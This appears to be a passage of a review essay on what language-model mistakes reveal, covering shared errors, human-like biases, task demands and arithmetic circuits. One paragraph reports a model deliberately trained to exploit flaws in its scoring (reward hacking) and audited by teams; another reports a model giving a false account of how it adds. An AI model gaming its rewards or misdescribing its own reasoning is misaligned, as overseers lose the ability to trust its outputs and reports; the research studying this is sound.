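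Differences in agreement from one pair of models to another are better evidence, because all the models answered the same questions. On the larger leaderboard, agreement on wrong answers was about 7 percentage points higher for models from the same company and about 8 points higher for models with the same basic design, even after Kim and colleagues accounted for accuracy. Tempting options alone can't easily explain these differences. Shared training data could, but so could reusing training methods or building new models from old ones, which companies also do. Two Llama models from Meta, one of them built by adding vision to a related text model, gave the same answer to 97% of the questions they both got wrong. A Google model and one from the company Writer agreed on 99.9%, although neither company had announced any connection between the two models.

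Better models tend to make more similar mistakes, which is harder to interpret. Goel and colleagues doubt that question difficulty explains this trend, because they found that models were only slightly more similar on harder questions. But tempting wrong answers and faulty answer keys could contribute, since better models have already eliminated most of their other errors.

In *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models*, Tieman and Markou (2026) tried to account for lures directly. For each pair among 38 models, they used the other 36 to estimate how strongly each question's wrong options attracted models in general. They also had every model respond to 100 open-ended prompts and used a file-compression program to measure how similar the models' writing was. Compressing two texts together saves more space if they share patterns.

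The pairs of models with the most similar writing also shared more wrong answers on ten separate benchmarks. Agreement, corrected so that 0 is chance, was 0.167 for the most similar pairs and 0.086 for the least similar. The link is modest, but it is hard to attribute to the benchmark questions because the writing came from different prompts. This suggests that something about the models themselves makes them fail together.

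The score doesn't show what the models have in common. Its correction accounts for tempting wrong options, but it assumes that each model's errors are spread independently across the questions, so questions that are hard for every model still raise the score. Tieman and Markou acknowledge that their measure can't distinguish models that fail on the same questions from models that tend to choose the same wrong options.

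A shortcut in the test's format can also make models fail on the same items. Ali (2026), in *Where Cross-Question Structure in LLM Errors Comes From*, looked for groups of questions that 24 models tended to get right or wrong together, which might point to missing knowledge. Apart from overall skill, the largest pattern was a preference for certain answer letters. When Ali rotated the options, the pattern followed the letter rather than the question. It depended mainly on one small model, Llama-3.2-1B, and only a weaker pattern remained without that model. Rotating the options is an easy check that would also reveal whether two models agree on wrong answers because both favour the letter C when unsure.

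Another check is to compare the models' written reasoning. *Same Answer, Different Reasons* (2026) compares the reasoning that language models write in English and in another language when both versions reach the same answer. The reasoning was least similar on hard questions, where shared wrong answers were also concentrated. So two solvers can make the same mistake on a hard question and give quite different reasons for it.

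For a stricter comparison, researchers could take only the questions both models missed and check whether the pair chose the same wrong option more often than other models that missed those questions. This removes most of the effect of difficulty and of wrong options that attract every model. Any remaining agreement would suggest that the pair has something in common, but that could be a false statement both learned from the same web page. To find out whether it is a shortcut, researchers would need to test both models on diagnostic items for the suspected cue.

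## Do human-like mistakes show human-like processing?

Language models make some of the systematic errors that psychologists have documented in people. For example, people tend to prefer a treatment with a 90% survival rate to one with a 10% mortality rate, although the two are the same. A model with this preference may weigh gains and losses as people do, but it may also have learned the preference from text that people wrote, or arrived at it in some other way. A shared bias is good evidence of a shared process only if the model would be unlikely to show that bias for another reason.

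In *On Benchmarking Human-like Intelligence in Machines* (2025), Ying, Collins and colleagues distinguish "human-level" systems, which are as accurate as people, from "human-like" ones, which also resemble people in their errors and uncertainty. They point out that even a system with human-like judgments may have entirely non-human internal representations.

### The same bias with different mistakes

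In *CogBattery*, Hou, Jiang and colleagues (2026) gave 54 openly available language models text versions of 13 psychological tasks and compared the results with published human data. One task was the 2-back, in which the solver sees a series of letters and says whether each one matches the letter two places earlier. In the series G, V, G, G, K, the third letter is a match. The fourth is a near-match, because G appeared one and three places earlier but not two. The fifth is an ordinary non-match.

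Both people and models wrongly accepted near-matches more often than ordinary non-matches. But the models also accepted 32.8% of the ordinary non-matches, compared with 7.1% for people. The models said "match" only 4.8 percentage points more often for real matches than for near-matches, compared with 36.7 points for people. Sixteen models gave nearly the same answer every time, but most of the others also accepted too many ordinary non-matches.

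The shared bias probably has different causes in people and models. People had to remember the letters, and they may accept a near-match because they remember the letter but not its place. The models still had all the earlier letters in their input, so they didn't have to remember them. Many of the models may have been bad at the task. Of the 32 that told matches from non-matches better than chance, 19 still scored below 60% on a measure where guessing gives 50%.

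In the Stroop task, people see a colour word printed in ink of a different colour, such as "red" in blue ink, and have to name the ink colour. The models received the ink colour as a written label. The last row of the table follows from the two above it.

| | People | Models |
|---|---|---|
| Right when word and colour agree | 97.6% | 92.6% |
| Right when they conflict | 92.5% | 55.5% |
| Answered with the word when they conflict | 4.2% | 37.6% |
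| Share of conflict errors that were the word | 56% | 84% |

Models and people were both less accurate when the word and the colour conflicted, and both usually erred by giving the word instead of the colour. The models' accuracy fell by 37 points and people's by 5. The usual explanation for people is that reading is so well practised that they can't help doing it. That explanation doesn't easily apply to a model that receives both the word and the colour as text. In the nine largest models, the fall in accuracy was not reliably different from people's, but this wouldn't show that they had the difficulty people have in naming the ink colour of a printed word.

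The contrast was even clearer when the task was repeating digits. Both models and people did worse backwards than forwards, but the models did much better than people on nine digits forwards (75.0% against 32.7%) and much worse on three digits backwards (61.1% against 96.1%).

The models came closer to people on a false-memory task. People who study words such as "bed", "rest" and "tired" often believe later that they also saw "sleep". People accepted related words like this 45.7 points more often than unrelated new words. Among the 21 models that could tell studied words from new ones, the difference was about 40 points. Associations between words could produce this error in both people and models, and a language model learns many such associations from text.

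Hou and colleagues didn't test people on the text versions, so some of the differences may come from the change of format. They also didn't test the leading closed models. Still, their results are a good reason to compare whole sets of errors and not just the direction of a bias.

*Mistakes as Epistemic Signatures*, a paper from the machine-learning conference ICML 2026, proposes a typology of errors for any artificial or biological agent, in any subject. It argues that broad statistics such as error consistency can miss details that reveal a solver's strategy. In the Stroop task, one such detail is whether the wrong answer was the word or an unrelated colour. But categories broad enough for every subject may also group errors with different causes. For example, "responded to the wrong item" would describe many errors in both the 2-back and Stroop tasks without explaining them. The paper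 also warns against studying errors without considering the rest of an agent's behaviour.

### Does the stew get warmer?

In *Reasoning as Pattern Matching*, Studdiford and Lupyan (2026) argue that people and models share errors, down to individual questions, because both match patterns. They use "pattern matching" to mean responding to the whole familiar situation, including details that shouldn't matter, instead of applying an abstract model of how the world works. They tested 142 people and 46 models on 433 short questions about everyday events, each with two possible answers. In one, the soup is on the table and Ali turns on the stove. They counted "the soup gets colder" as the right answer.

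People were right 71% of the time, and Google's Gemma-4-12B, the model that best matched their answers, was right 61%. Across 22 groups of questions (11 kinds, each in two formats), the correlation between people's accuracy and the strength of the model's preference for the right answer was 0.89. This correlation may reflect only that the same kinds of question were hard for both.

Comparing individual questions within each group is more relevant, and it gave a weaker result. Across the 42 openly available models, when a model's preference for the right answer was one standard deviation stronger, the share of people who got that question right was about 2.7 percentage points higher. This hardly changed when Studdiford and Lupyan accounted for how common the wording was. So people and models seem to share errors on individual questions, but the link is modest on average.

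In one example, coffee was on the table and Ali turned on the stove, and 79% of people said the coffee would get colder. When stew replaced the coffee, fewer than 1% said the stew would get colder. Gemma-4-12B was even more sensitive than people to such changes of object, although its answers to these questions matched theirs only moderately (a correlation of 0.40).

Careless participants could also have produced a low human score, so Studdiford and Lupyan excluded 20 people who failed attention checks or answered too quickly. They also asked a second group to retry the questions its members had got wrong and explain their choices. People often repeated their mistakes and defended them. The researchers estimated that a wrong first answer made a wrong second answer about 3.8 times as likely, which would not happen if people were guessing at random.

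Participants recruited online may also have used a language model, which would make their errors match a model's even if people and models process the task differently. The researchers collected the main data in January 2025 and found no separate cluster of people whose answers were suspiciously close to a model's. That check could miss occasional use by many participants.

A bigger problem is that some of these answers may not be mistakes. If fewer than 1% of people choose the official answer when guessing would give 50%, they are probably reading the question differently from its designers. Someone who hears that the stew is on the table and Ali turns on the stove may assume that Ali is about to heat the stew, since there is little other reason to mention the stove. "Warmer" is then a sensible answer. This problem is not unusual. When Ying and colleagues gave people questions from nine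 AI benchmarks, mostly about social and moral judgments, they agreed with the official answers only 69.7% of the time.

Researchers could test this by adding that the stew stays on the table all day. If people then said "colder" and models still said "warmer", the original error would be poor evidence that both reason in the same way. Researchers could also replace the stew and other familiar objects with invented ones. If familiar content drives the errors, both people's and models' errors should then vary less from object to object.

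Studdiford and Lupyan also examined the models' *attention heads*, the parts that carry information from one word to another. Some heads responded mainly to content, such as whether the object was a painting or a mountain, and others to the relation that determined the answer, such as "north of". Switching off the content heads reduced the resemblance between Gemma-4-12B's answers and people's more than switching off the relation heads or randomly chosen heads did. But it also caused the largest drop in the model's preference for right answers, so some of the lost resemblance may be due to general damage. The experiment is evidence about how the model produces human-like answers, but it can't show that people produce them in the same way.

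The most accurate models, DeepSeek-R1 (90% correct) and GPT-5.2 (87%), were less like people and avoided many common human mistakes. Studdiford and Lupyan suspect that these models still match patterns, only better. They may be right, but if pattern matching can explain both shared errors and their absence, the account needs a prediction that could fail, such as that even very accurate models should remain sensitive to irrelevant changes of object when the questions get harder.

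### Errors learned from people

A language model may make human errors because it learned from text written by people who make them. Itzhak, Belinkov and Stanovsky (2025), in *Planted in Pretraining, Swayed by Finetuning*, investigated which stage of training produces such biases. Models first learn from a large body of text (pretraining) and then from a smaller set of example instructions and answers (fine-tuning). The researchers fine-tuned two pretrained models, OLMo-7B and T5-11B, separately on their own instructions and on each other's, then measured 32 biases. Models with the same pretraining had more similar biases than models with the same fine-tuning.

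This suggests that the biases mostly come from pretraining, but it doesn't show that human errors in the text caused them. The two pretrained models also differed in size and design, and either difference could affect their biases.

Another approach is to give models new questions. Some famous human errors are useful here because their corrections are also famous. In the Monty Hall problem, a contestant picks one of three doors, one of which hides a car. The host, who knows where the car is, opens another door with no car behind it. Switching to the last door then wins two times in three, but most people think it makes no difference. A model that answers "switch" may have worked this out or may be repeating its training data.

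*How reliable are LLMs when it comes to playing dice?* (Avena, Bet and Busoni, 2026) gives a version of the Monty Hall problem with a different answer. Two doors hide sheep and one hides a car, but the contestant wants a particular "golden" sheep, which the host can't tell from the ordinary one. The host opens another door, chosen at random from those with a sheep, and reveals the ordinary sheep. If the contestant's door has the golden sheep, the host was certain to reveal the ordinary one. If it has the car, the chance was only a half. If it has the ordinary sheep, the host could not have revealed that sheep. The probability that the contestant's door has the golden sheep is therefore 1 ÷ (1 + ½) = ⅔, so the contestant should not switch.

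This is a good diagnostic item because the usual human intuition leads to "no difference", recall of the famous solution leads to "switch", and correct reasoning leads to "don't switch". Several models answered "switch", which is a mistake a well-read person might also make, but not the intuitive error the puzzle is known for. Across a set of classic puzzles, disguising the wording lowered the models' accuracy by more than 20% on average. This drop may underestimate how much they relied on recall, because some of the stronger models recognised the original puzzles anyway.

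Visual illusions pose the same problem. Sun, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Do VLMs Perceive or Recall?*, tested models on figures such as two equal circles that look unequal because of the circles around them. GPT-5 was right on 91.7% of the original illusions. When the researchers altered the figures so that, for example, the two circles really were different sizes, its accuracy fell to 4.5%. Without the surrounding patterns that cause the illusion, the same changes lowered its accuracy only from 96.6% to 52.2%. GPT-5 therefore had some trouble seeing the differences, but the familiar figures made it do much worse. Its right answers on the originals probably came largely from recall. Ullman (2024), in *The Illusion-Illusion*, had already found that many models reported illusions in pictures that only resembled well-known illusions.

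Newer models can also give the human answer because of what is in the picture. For *Classical visual illusions in vision-language models under an instruction ladder*, Watanabe (2026) drew 300 new images of 25 illusions. In one, the Müller-Lyer illusion, two equal lines look unequal because the fins at their ends point in different directions. Some images left out the fins, and others swapped them between the lines, so a model that always answered "top" would name the line that looks longer to people only half the time. When Claude Sonnet 5.5 could reason first and named one of the lines, it always chose the one that looks longer to people, even after Watanabe told it that the lines were equal. But across all the illusions, when asked which line was *actually* longer, or a similar question of fact, it gave the illusory answer less than 1% of the time.

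For some other figures, the models seem to answer by recognizing the figure. In the Kanizsa triangle, three notched discs make people see a triangle that isn't drawn. When Watanabe turned the notches outwards, which removes the illusion for people, the models still reported a triangle at least 90% of the time.

Even the Müller-Lyer result doesn't show that the model sees as people do. Using new drawings rules out memory of a particular picture, but the model may have learned from text that a line with outward fins looks longer and applied this to the drawings. Watanabe acknowledges that the data can't rule this out. A stricter test would check models for a human bias before anyone has published findings about it. The models couldn't then have learned the bias from a description, though they may still have picked it up from writing in which people showed it without anyone noticing.

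The surest way to rule out human text as the explanation is to train a model without any. In *Language Models Trained to do Arithmetic Predict Human Risky and Intertemporal Choice*, Zhu, Yan and Griffiths (2024) trained a small network only on a million computer-generated arithmetic problems of the kind used to work out what a gamble is worth on average. They used the network's internal activity to predict people's choices between gambles. In the largest set of gambles, its activity after training accounted for 70.8% of the variation in choices, compared with 21.0% before training.

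So a resemblance to human choices doesn't have to come from human text. But the researchers used this network's activity to predict human choices. The network did not choose any gambles itself, so this is weaker evidence than if it had made human-like mistakes unprompted. The prediction still accounted for 61.4% of the variation when half the answers in the training sums had the wrong sign.

Centaur is a language model fine-tuned on more than 10 million human choices from 160 psychological tasks. It predicts people's behaviour better than models that psychologists built for the individual tasks, but it learned to do so from human answers, including mistakes. Pirolli's *Not Even Wrong* (2025) argues that Centaur is a step towards a unified model of behaviour without cognition. *Taming the Centaur(s) with LAPITHS* (2026) adds that Centaur reproduces the human mix of planning ahead and repeating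 rewarded choices without an explicit mechanism for planning. Centaur may have learned such a mechanism in its weights, but its human-like choices can't establish this, because it was trained to match human choices by any means.

### Competence of another kind

If human-like errors are weak evidence of a human-like process, errors that differ from people's are also weak evidence that a model lacks an ability. In one CogBattery task, the solver must respond to one colour and hold back for another. People wrongly responded on 21.4% of the trials where they should have held back, while the nine largest models never did. The models had no time pressure, so they may not have better self-control, but the difference in errors doesn't show that they lack an ability.

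Millière and Rathkopf (2024), in *Anthropocentric bias in language model evaluation*, use the term "mechanistic chauvinism" for the assumption that a model lacks real competence if it solves a task differently from people. In their example, a model that has learned a general method for adding is competent even if no person adds that way, but a model that looks up memorised sums is not.

Ordinary computers make mistakes in addition that a pupil would be unlikely to make. In many programming languages, 0.1 + 0.2 comes out as 0.30000000000000004, because the computer stores numbers in binary and can't represent 0.1 exactly. This doesn't mean computers can't add, because the error comes from a general method with limited precision. A table of memorised sums would fail on any sum it didn't contain, however simple.

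## When do mistakes hide a competence the model has?

Some mistakes come from the ability being tested, as when a computer gets 0.1 + 0.2 slightly wrong because of how it adds, but others have little to do with it. The dogs that failed to find a hidden reward seem to have been able to keep track of it, but the container that carried it misled them. The experiments that showed this are a good guide for anyone who suspects that a test underrates a model.

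### Following the container

In 2004 Emma Collier-Baker and colleagues found that dogs passed the standard test of tracking hidden objects only when the empty container ended up next to the box with the reward. The dogs were following the container, which led them to both right and wrong answers. The test therefore didn't measure whether dogs can track hidden objects, and that question remained open.

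Voudouris and colleagues cite a 2014 study by Corsin Müller and colleagues, in which using a container to move the reward also made dogs do worse on *visible* displacement tasks. Dogs can watch where the reward goes in those tasks, so an inability to imagine hidden movements can't explain the extra errors.

Holly Miller, Thomas Zentall and colleagues (2009) tested dogs without the moving container. They hid a treat in one of two boxes at the ends of a beam and then turned the beam. The dogs found the treat after a quarter turn, which left both boxes in new positions, but failed after a half turn, which put each box where the other had been. They also failed after a quarter turn when they couldn't see which way the beam turned, so they weren't simply smelling the food.

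### Auxiliary demands

The distracting container is an auxiliary demand, because the dog has to ignore it as well as keep track of the reward. Psychologists who study children have long argued about such demands, since a young child may fail a test by misunderstanding the question. In *Auxiliary task demands mask the capabilities of smaller language models* (2024), Jennifer Hu and Michael Frank tested language models on the same abilities with more and less demanding methods. For example, one can test grammar by asking a model which of two sentences is correct, or by comparing the probabilities it assigns to them, which is less demanding. Models did worse with the more demanding methods, and the gap was largest for small models with little training.

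Guessing alone can produce a gap of this kind. If a researcher replaces an open question with a choice between two answers, a model that only guesses will go from almost 0% to 50% accuracy. Weak models guess most, so they gain most, even if the old format hid no competence.

The dog experiments suggest two checks. One is to remove the demand but still require the ability, as Miller's team did with the quarter turn. The other is to keep the demand but not require the ability, as in the visible tasks. Suppose a model misses 40% of logic questions when the facts are in a large table, but only 10% when they are in plain sentences. If it also misreads 35% of the table's cells when it only has to copy them, the table is probably causing most of its errors. If it copies the cells perfectly, the plain sentences may have helped in some other way, perhaps by making the logic easier.

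### Sums that don't line up

The same checks are well suited to sums with long numbers. GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 split numbers into chunks of up to three digits, starting from the left. Commas in long numbers group the digits from the right, so that thousands line up with thousands. The table shows how the two groupings affect a sum.

| Grouping | First number | Second number | Answer |
|---|---|---|---|
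| From the left, answer no longer than the numbers | 331·456·2 | 420·735·1 | 752·191·3 |
| From the left, answer one digit longer | 831·456·2 | 420·735·1 | 125·219·13 |
| From the right | 8·314·562 | 4·207·351 | 12·521·913 |

In the top row, a model can add chunk by chunk and carry. In the middle row, the leading chunks and the carry add up to 1,252, which is one digit too many for a chunk, so every later digit of the answer shifts by one place. If the chunks are the problem, errors should cluster in sums like this one and go away when the model reads the numbers in chunks from the right.

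In 2024, Aaditya Singh and DJ Strouse found that most of GPT-3.5's addition errors were on sums whose answer was longer than the numbers being added. Typically the fourth digit was wrong, where the second chunk of the answer begins. When they put commas in the numbers to force the digits to be grouped from the right, accuracy rose by roughly 20 percentage points. If the model could add only by vague estimation, we wouldn't expect its errors to be concentrated in one digit of one kind of sum, or expect it to make fewer of them when commas were added.

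### Did Lisa know about the curtains?

A model can also fail because of how it responds. In each story of a faux pas test, someone says something hurtful without realising it. For example, Jill has just put up new curtains in her new house, and her friend Lisa tells her they are horrible and she should buy new ones. The question is whether Lisa knew the curtains were new, and the right answer is "no", as it is for every story in the test.

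James Strachan and colleagues gave this test to people and language models in 2024. GPT-4 did worse than people, while Meta's LLaMA2-70B was almost perfect. But when GPT-4 was wrong, it tended to reply that the story did not give enough information rather than answer "yes". That reply is strictly true, since nobody in the story mentions what Lisa knew.

The team suspected that GPT-4 had made the inference but did not commit to an answer, so they asked whether it was *more likely* that Lisa knew or didn't know. GPT-4 answered this correctly. A model that couldn't work out what Lisa knew should still have had trouble, unless the new wording made "didn't know" easy to guess.

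To check for that, the researchers wrote new versions of the stories, including some in which the speaker probably did know. GPT-4's answers changed with the evidence, but LLaMA2-70B's did not reliably do so. The team concluded that LLaMA2-70B had probably done well on the original test because it was biased towards saying that people don't know things, so the original scores had ranked the two models the wrong way round. Someone who excused GPT-4's mistakes based only on the reworded question could not have noticed this, because a model that always chose "didn't know" would have passed that question too.

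### Puzzles with a thousand moves

A task's demands are harder to separate from the ability it tests when the task is long. In *The Illusion of Thinking* (June 2025), Parshin Shojaee and colleagues at Apple gave reasoning models puzzles of increasing size. One was the Tower of Hanoi, in which the solver moves a stack of disks from one peg to another, one at a time, never putting a larger disk on a smaller one. The models solved small versions, but beyond a certain size their accuracy fell to zero. They also wrote less reasoning as the puzzles neared that size, although they had room for more. The team took this as evidence of a basic limit on the models' reasoning.

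Alex Lawsen replied that the models had run into limits on output instead. A tower of n disks needs at least 2ⁿ − 1 moves, so 10 disks need 1,023 moves and 15 disks need 32,767. At ten tokens a move, the solution for 15 disks would take about 330,000 tokens, and the models could write only 64,000. When Lawsen asked for a short program to print the moves, models did well on 15 disks. He also pointed out that some of the test's River Crossing puzzles had no solution. In these puzzles, pairs of people cross a river under restrictions on who may be left with whom. With a boat that holds three people, at most five pairs can cross, but the test included puzzles with six or more.

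These objections are right about the items they cover, but both leave errors unexplained. By the same estimate, 10 disks need only about 10,000 tokens, yet accuracy had already collapsed at that size. A model that ran out of space would also make correct moves and then stop, but the models often made illegal moves. In River Crossing, they failed with three pairs, which can be solved in 11 moves. Asking for a program is also a slightly different test, because the Tower of Hanoi is a standard textbook exercise and a model may remember the code.

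Iñaki Dellibarda Varela and colleagues repeated both puzzles in July 2025, and their results partly supported each side of the dispute. When they used only River Crossing puzzles that had solutions, models solved versions with more than 100 pairs. This is less impressive than it sounds, because with a large enough boat a model can repeat the same few crossings for any number of pairs. On the Tower of Hanoi, the models still struggled at around eight disks, even when allowed to work in stages.

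Much of that difficulty may come from small slips that add up. A solver that gets each move right 99.9% of the time will finish 8 disks (255 moves) without an error 77% of the time, 10 disks 36% of the time and 15 disks almost never. Elliot Meyerson and colleagues tested a remedy in November 2025. They gave a language model the strategy and the current position, asked for one move at a time, and chose each move by a vote among several copies of the model. The system solved 20 disks, making more than a million moves without a mistake.

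So the models could make the individual moves. Meyerson's experiment can't show that they could have found the strategy, because the prompt contained it. But Shojaee's team also gave models the strategy, without the voting, and accuracy still collapsed at about the same puzzle size. That suggests the main problem was carrying out a long procedure without a mistake, at least for models in 2025.

### Worse than guessing

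If a model gets 20% on a test with two options per question, reversing all its answers would give 80%. A model that scores this far below chance must therefore be picking up something that correlates with the right answer and using it backwards. The language models that scored below 10% on half of HANS did this by relying on the words shared by the two sentences in each pair.

Scores only a little below chance are harder to interpret. *TASTE* (Baig, Joren and Benton), a test of research judgement, asked 19 models which of two AI safety research proposals experienced researchers had preferred. Other researchers agreed with the recorded preferences an estimated 77% of the time. On the 92 pairs tested, the models scored from 41% to 60%, and seven scored below 50%.

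A score below 50% could still be bad luck. A model that guesses on 92 pairs gets 46 right on average, and between 37 and 55 about 95% of the time. A low score is therefore hard to attribute to guessing only if the model got 36 pairs (39%) or fewer right. The lowest score, 41% for Gemini 3.1 Pro, is above that cutoff. If 19 models were all guessing, the chance that at least one would score 41% or lower is about two in three.

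Even a limit of 39% is too high, because the pairs are not independent. They use only 50 proposals, and some proposals appear in ten pairs. A model that undervalues one popular proposal can get ten pairs wrong as a result. If the 92 pairs held only as much information as 46 independent ones, the limit would be about 33%.

A score near chance can also combine two opposite patterns. Anthropic's Fable 5 got 60% overall. According to the summary of *TASTE* on the forum LessWrong, it got 69% on the 74 pairs whose proposals answered different research questions. It therefore got only about four of the other 18 pairs right, where both proposals answered the same question. A guessing model would do that badly about 1.5% of the time, so this is better evidence of a contrary rule than any of the overall scores, although 18 pairs are still very few.

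Baig and colleagues have a good candidate for the rule. The models seem to have judged which proposal better answered the question, when the researchers had judged which was the better research. Both the human raters and the models were told not to focus on how well a proposal answered the question. But when both proposals answered the same question, 42% of the models' written justifications relied on this anyway, compared with 5% for the other pairs. Hiding the question raised accuracy on the 18 pairs by 17 percentage points, or about three pairs.

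### Fair comparisons with people

The 77% in this study is also a demanding standard. The researchers scored the proposals alone, then discussed their disagreements in pairs and revised their scores. Before the discussions, agreement across all proposals for the same question was 53%, barely better than chance. A commenter on LessWrong objected that the models had no such discussion. One of the researchers replied that models can use extra reasoning time instead, but conceded it might be fairer to say that the models did worse than pairs of researchers who had talked.

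To address this problem, Chaz Firestone suggests in *Performance vs. competence in human–machine comparisons* (2020) that researchers put human limits on machines, for instance by blurring a network's pictures, or put machine limits on people. For example, image networks have labelled patterns of yellow and black stripes "school bus", but they have to choose from a fixed list of objects, and "stripes" may not be on it. When Zhenglong Zhou and Firestone gave people such pictures and the networks' own labels, people could often pick the label that the network had chosen, so the mistake came partly from the list.

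People and models should also get matching instructions. In one comparison, people had practised on sentences with several nested clauses, while language models got no preparation and did worse. When Andrew Lampinen later gave large models a short prompt with a few examples, they did better than the people had.

Millière and Rathkopf use the term "auxiliary oversight" for the assumption that a model's failure always means it lacks the ability. They say that, besides the demands of the task, limits on computation and interference between processes inside the model can cause failures. A language model does a fixed amount of computation for each token it writes, so it may fail at a task when it must answer in one word, even if it could do the task in a paragraph. Interference can occur when a small network learning a kind of arithmetic memorises answers before it develops a general method, because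 the memorised answers can override the method for a while.

*TasteVal* (Sherburn, 2026) removes one auxiliary demand, coding. It tests how well a model plans experiments and draws conclusions from them, while a separate AI system writes all the code, so poor coding can't hide good planning. The best model, Claude Opus 5.5, needed less than half as much computing time for its experiments as the best human expert to reach the same results (a ratio of 2.3, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.15 to 4.37). Although *TASTE* checks agreement with researchers' opinions rather than results, this suggests that a model's near-chance score on *TASTE* is poor evidence that it has no judgement about research.

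### When is an excuse a good one?

One objection is that anyone can defend any model by blaming some feature of the test. If every failure can be excused this way, no failure can be evidence that a model lacks an ability.

An excuse for a model's errors is worth taking seriously if it predicts which errors will disappear when the demand is removed and which will remain. The explanation of the arithmetic errors did this well because it identified a particular kind of sum and a simple fix. Puzzles with six or more pairs and a boat for three were unsolvable, which excuses failures on those puzzles but not on puzzles with three pairs. In *TASTE*, the models' attention to the research question can explain errors mainly on the 18 pairs that shared a research question. Three more correct pairs would raise a model's score from 48% to only about 51%, so most of its poor score would still need another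 explanation.

The fix must also not do the model's work for it. If a teacher suspects that a pupil fails long division because of untidy handwriting, she can give the pupil squared paper. If she instead writes in the first three digits of each answer, the pupil will also get more sums right, even if handwriting was never the problem. The strategy in Meyerson's prompt does the model's work if the test is whether it can find a way to solve the puzzle, but not if the test is whether it can follow instructions.

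Whether a demand is auxiliary likewise depends on what the test is for. Someone testing whether a model understands the Tower of Hanoi can reasonably ignore a slip at move 612, but someone who needs the model to carry out a thousand steps unsupervised can't. In that case, completing the steps without a slip is the ability being tested.

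## Do strategies inferred from mistakes match what is found inside models?

Animal researchers usually have to infer a strategy from behaviour. They can record from a brain or damage part of it, but they can't copy the animal, change one thing and repeat the same trial. Researchers who have a model's weights can do all of this. They can also put a shortcut or a fault into a model and check whether it can be inferred from the model's mistakes.

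### Planting a cue

A direct way to check error analysis would be to train some models on data with a false cue and others on the same data without it, then give all the answers to analysts who don't know which models are which. The second group would show how often analysts report a cue that isn't there. If they reported a cue in 16 of 20 models that had one but also in 12 of 20 that didn't, a report would be only 1.33 times as likely when the cue was present, so it would be weak evidence.

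The designers of the network that sorted stars and moons by position had planted that cue, so they already knew what to look for. LeGris and colleagues came closer to a blind test with their altered programs. The method reproduced nearly every error but identified the exact alteration only about two-thirds of the time.

Other experiments with planted cues have tested tools for explaining a network's answers, not methods for reading its errors. In 2022, Julius Adebayo and colleagues planted cues such as a blurred background in training pictures and confirmed that the networks relied on them. The explanation tools did poorly when users didn't know which cue to look for, especially when it was the blur. Some tools also pointed to a cue in networks that weren't using it.

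In 2025, Samuel Marks and colleagues trained a language model to exploit known flaws in the automatic scoring of its answers, for example by putting chocolate in recipes where it didn't belong. Four teams investigated the model without being told this, and three discovered it. The team that failed could only query the model, while the others also had its weights and training data. This suggests that behaviour alone may not be enough to reveal such a strategy, but only one team was limited to behaviour, and the training data could have helped the others even if they learned nothing from the weights.

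### How a model adds 36 and 59

Arithmetic is well suited to comparing a model's mistakes with its internal workings, because the right answers are certain and several teams have studied how models add. In 2025, researchers at Anthropic traced how Claude 3.5 Haiku, one of the company's smaller models, adds 36 and 59. They found two calculations running in parallel. One estimates the size of the answer by adding a number near 36 to a number near 60 to get about 92. The other works out only the last digit, which is 5 because one number ends in 6 and the other in 9. The model combines these results to get 95, the number near 92 that ends in 5.

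When the researchers asked the model how it got the answer, it described the school method of adding the ones, carrying the 1 and adding the tens. This account was false, because the activity they traced still showed the same two calculations. The model probably learned to explain sums from text written by people who carry, and learned to do the addition itself separately.

Each part of the model's method could fail on its own. The table shows the mistakes expected from each failure, along with those of a pupil who uses the school method but forgets to carry.

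| Fault | 36 + 59 | 32 + 54 |
|---|---|---|
| None | 95 | 86 |
| Estimate about ten too low or too high | 85 or 105 | 76 or 96 |
| Wrong last digit | 94 or 96, for example | 85 or 87, for example |
| Forgets to carry | 85 | 86 |

Forgetting to carry and making a bad estimate can both produce the answer 85. Someone who also read the model's own account would reasonably conclude that it had forgotten to carry. The sum 32 + 54 can distinguish the two faults because it needs no carrying.

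The Anthropic team also caused a wrong last digit on purpose. The model used the same step for 6 plus 9 to supply the year, 1995, in a reference to volume 36 of a journal. When the researchers replaced the activity for 6 plus 9 with that for 9 plus 9, the predicted year changed to 1998. This resembles Pfungst's 14 taps, because the suspected process determined which wrong answer should appear.

However, the traced steps are partly an approximation. The method in *Circuit Tracing* follows a "replacement model", in which easier-to-interpret components stand in for parts of the original. If a stand-in imitates the original badly, the trace may contain a step that the original doesn't use. Experiments that change the model's activity and check the answer, like the one with the journal, partly guard against this.

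### A bag of heuristics

In *Arithmetic Without Algorithms* (2024), Nikankin, Reusch and colleagues found a similar mixture of partial rules in four openly available models. They studied individual neurons, the units whose activity a network combines to produce its output. For 226 − 68, one neuron in Llama3-8B responds because the answer lies between 150 and 180. Other neurons respond to patterns such as an even first number. Each adds a little support for certain answers, and together they give 158 the most. The researchers call this a "bag of heuristics". About 200 neurons in each of the later layers were enough to account for most of the model's arithmetic.

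Switching off the neurons for a particular pattern lowered accuracy on sums with that pattern by 29 percentage points on average, from about 95%. Accuracy on other sums generally fell less, as expected if the neurons do what they seem to do. But the model still got most of the affected sums right, because other heuristics also supported the answer. A missing heuristic therefore doesn't produce a clear pattern of mistakes from which one could identify it.

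Nikankin and colleagues compared 50 sums that the model got right with 50 that it got wrong. The wrong ones had more matching neurons on average, so the errors do not seem to come from too few heuristics covering a sum. The neurons' combined support for the right answer was lower in the failed sums, but only slightly. The internal account therefore explains the model's usual success better than its failure on a particular sum.

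*Language Models Use Trigonometry to Do Addition* (2025) gives a rival account of a more orderly method in GPT-J, one of the same four models. In this account, the model represents numbers as positions on several circles, like the hand of a clock, and adds by turning the hand. For example, on a dial with ten positions, starting at 6 and moving forward 9 places leads to 5.

The two accounts may overlap, because a neuron that responds to every second number fits both a heuristic for even numbers and a dial with two positions. The researchers who studied GPT-J also couldn't isolate the step that combines the two numbers, and they say the clock method may be one of several. *Disentangling Mathematical Reasoning in LLMs* (2026) still describes a unified account of arithmetic as an open problem. Internal evidence can therefore also fit more than one explanation, although experiments on a model's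 internals can rule out many explanations that its behaviour can't.

### A carry that the model can't see coming

The strategy inferred from a model's errors better matches what is found inside it when the model writes its answer one digit at a time. When adding, such a model has to write the leftmost digit first, before it has worked out the carries from the right. Baeumel, van Genabith and Ostermann (2025), in *The Lookahead Limitation*, propose that models deal with this by looking only one digit ahead.

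For 147 + 293, the middle digits add up to 13, so they produce a carry and the answer starts with 4. For 147 + 255, the middle digits add up to 9. Whether they produce a carry depends on the last digits, which this rule ignores, so the model could start its answer with either 3 or 4.

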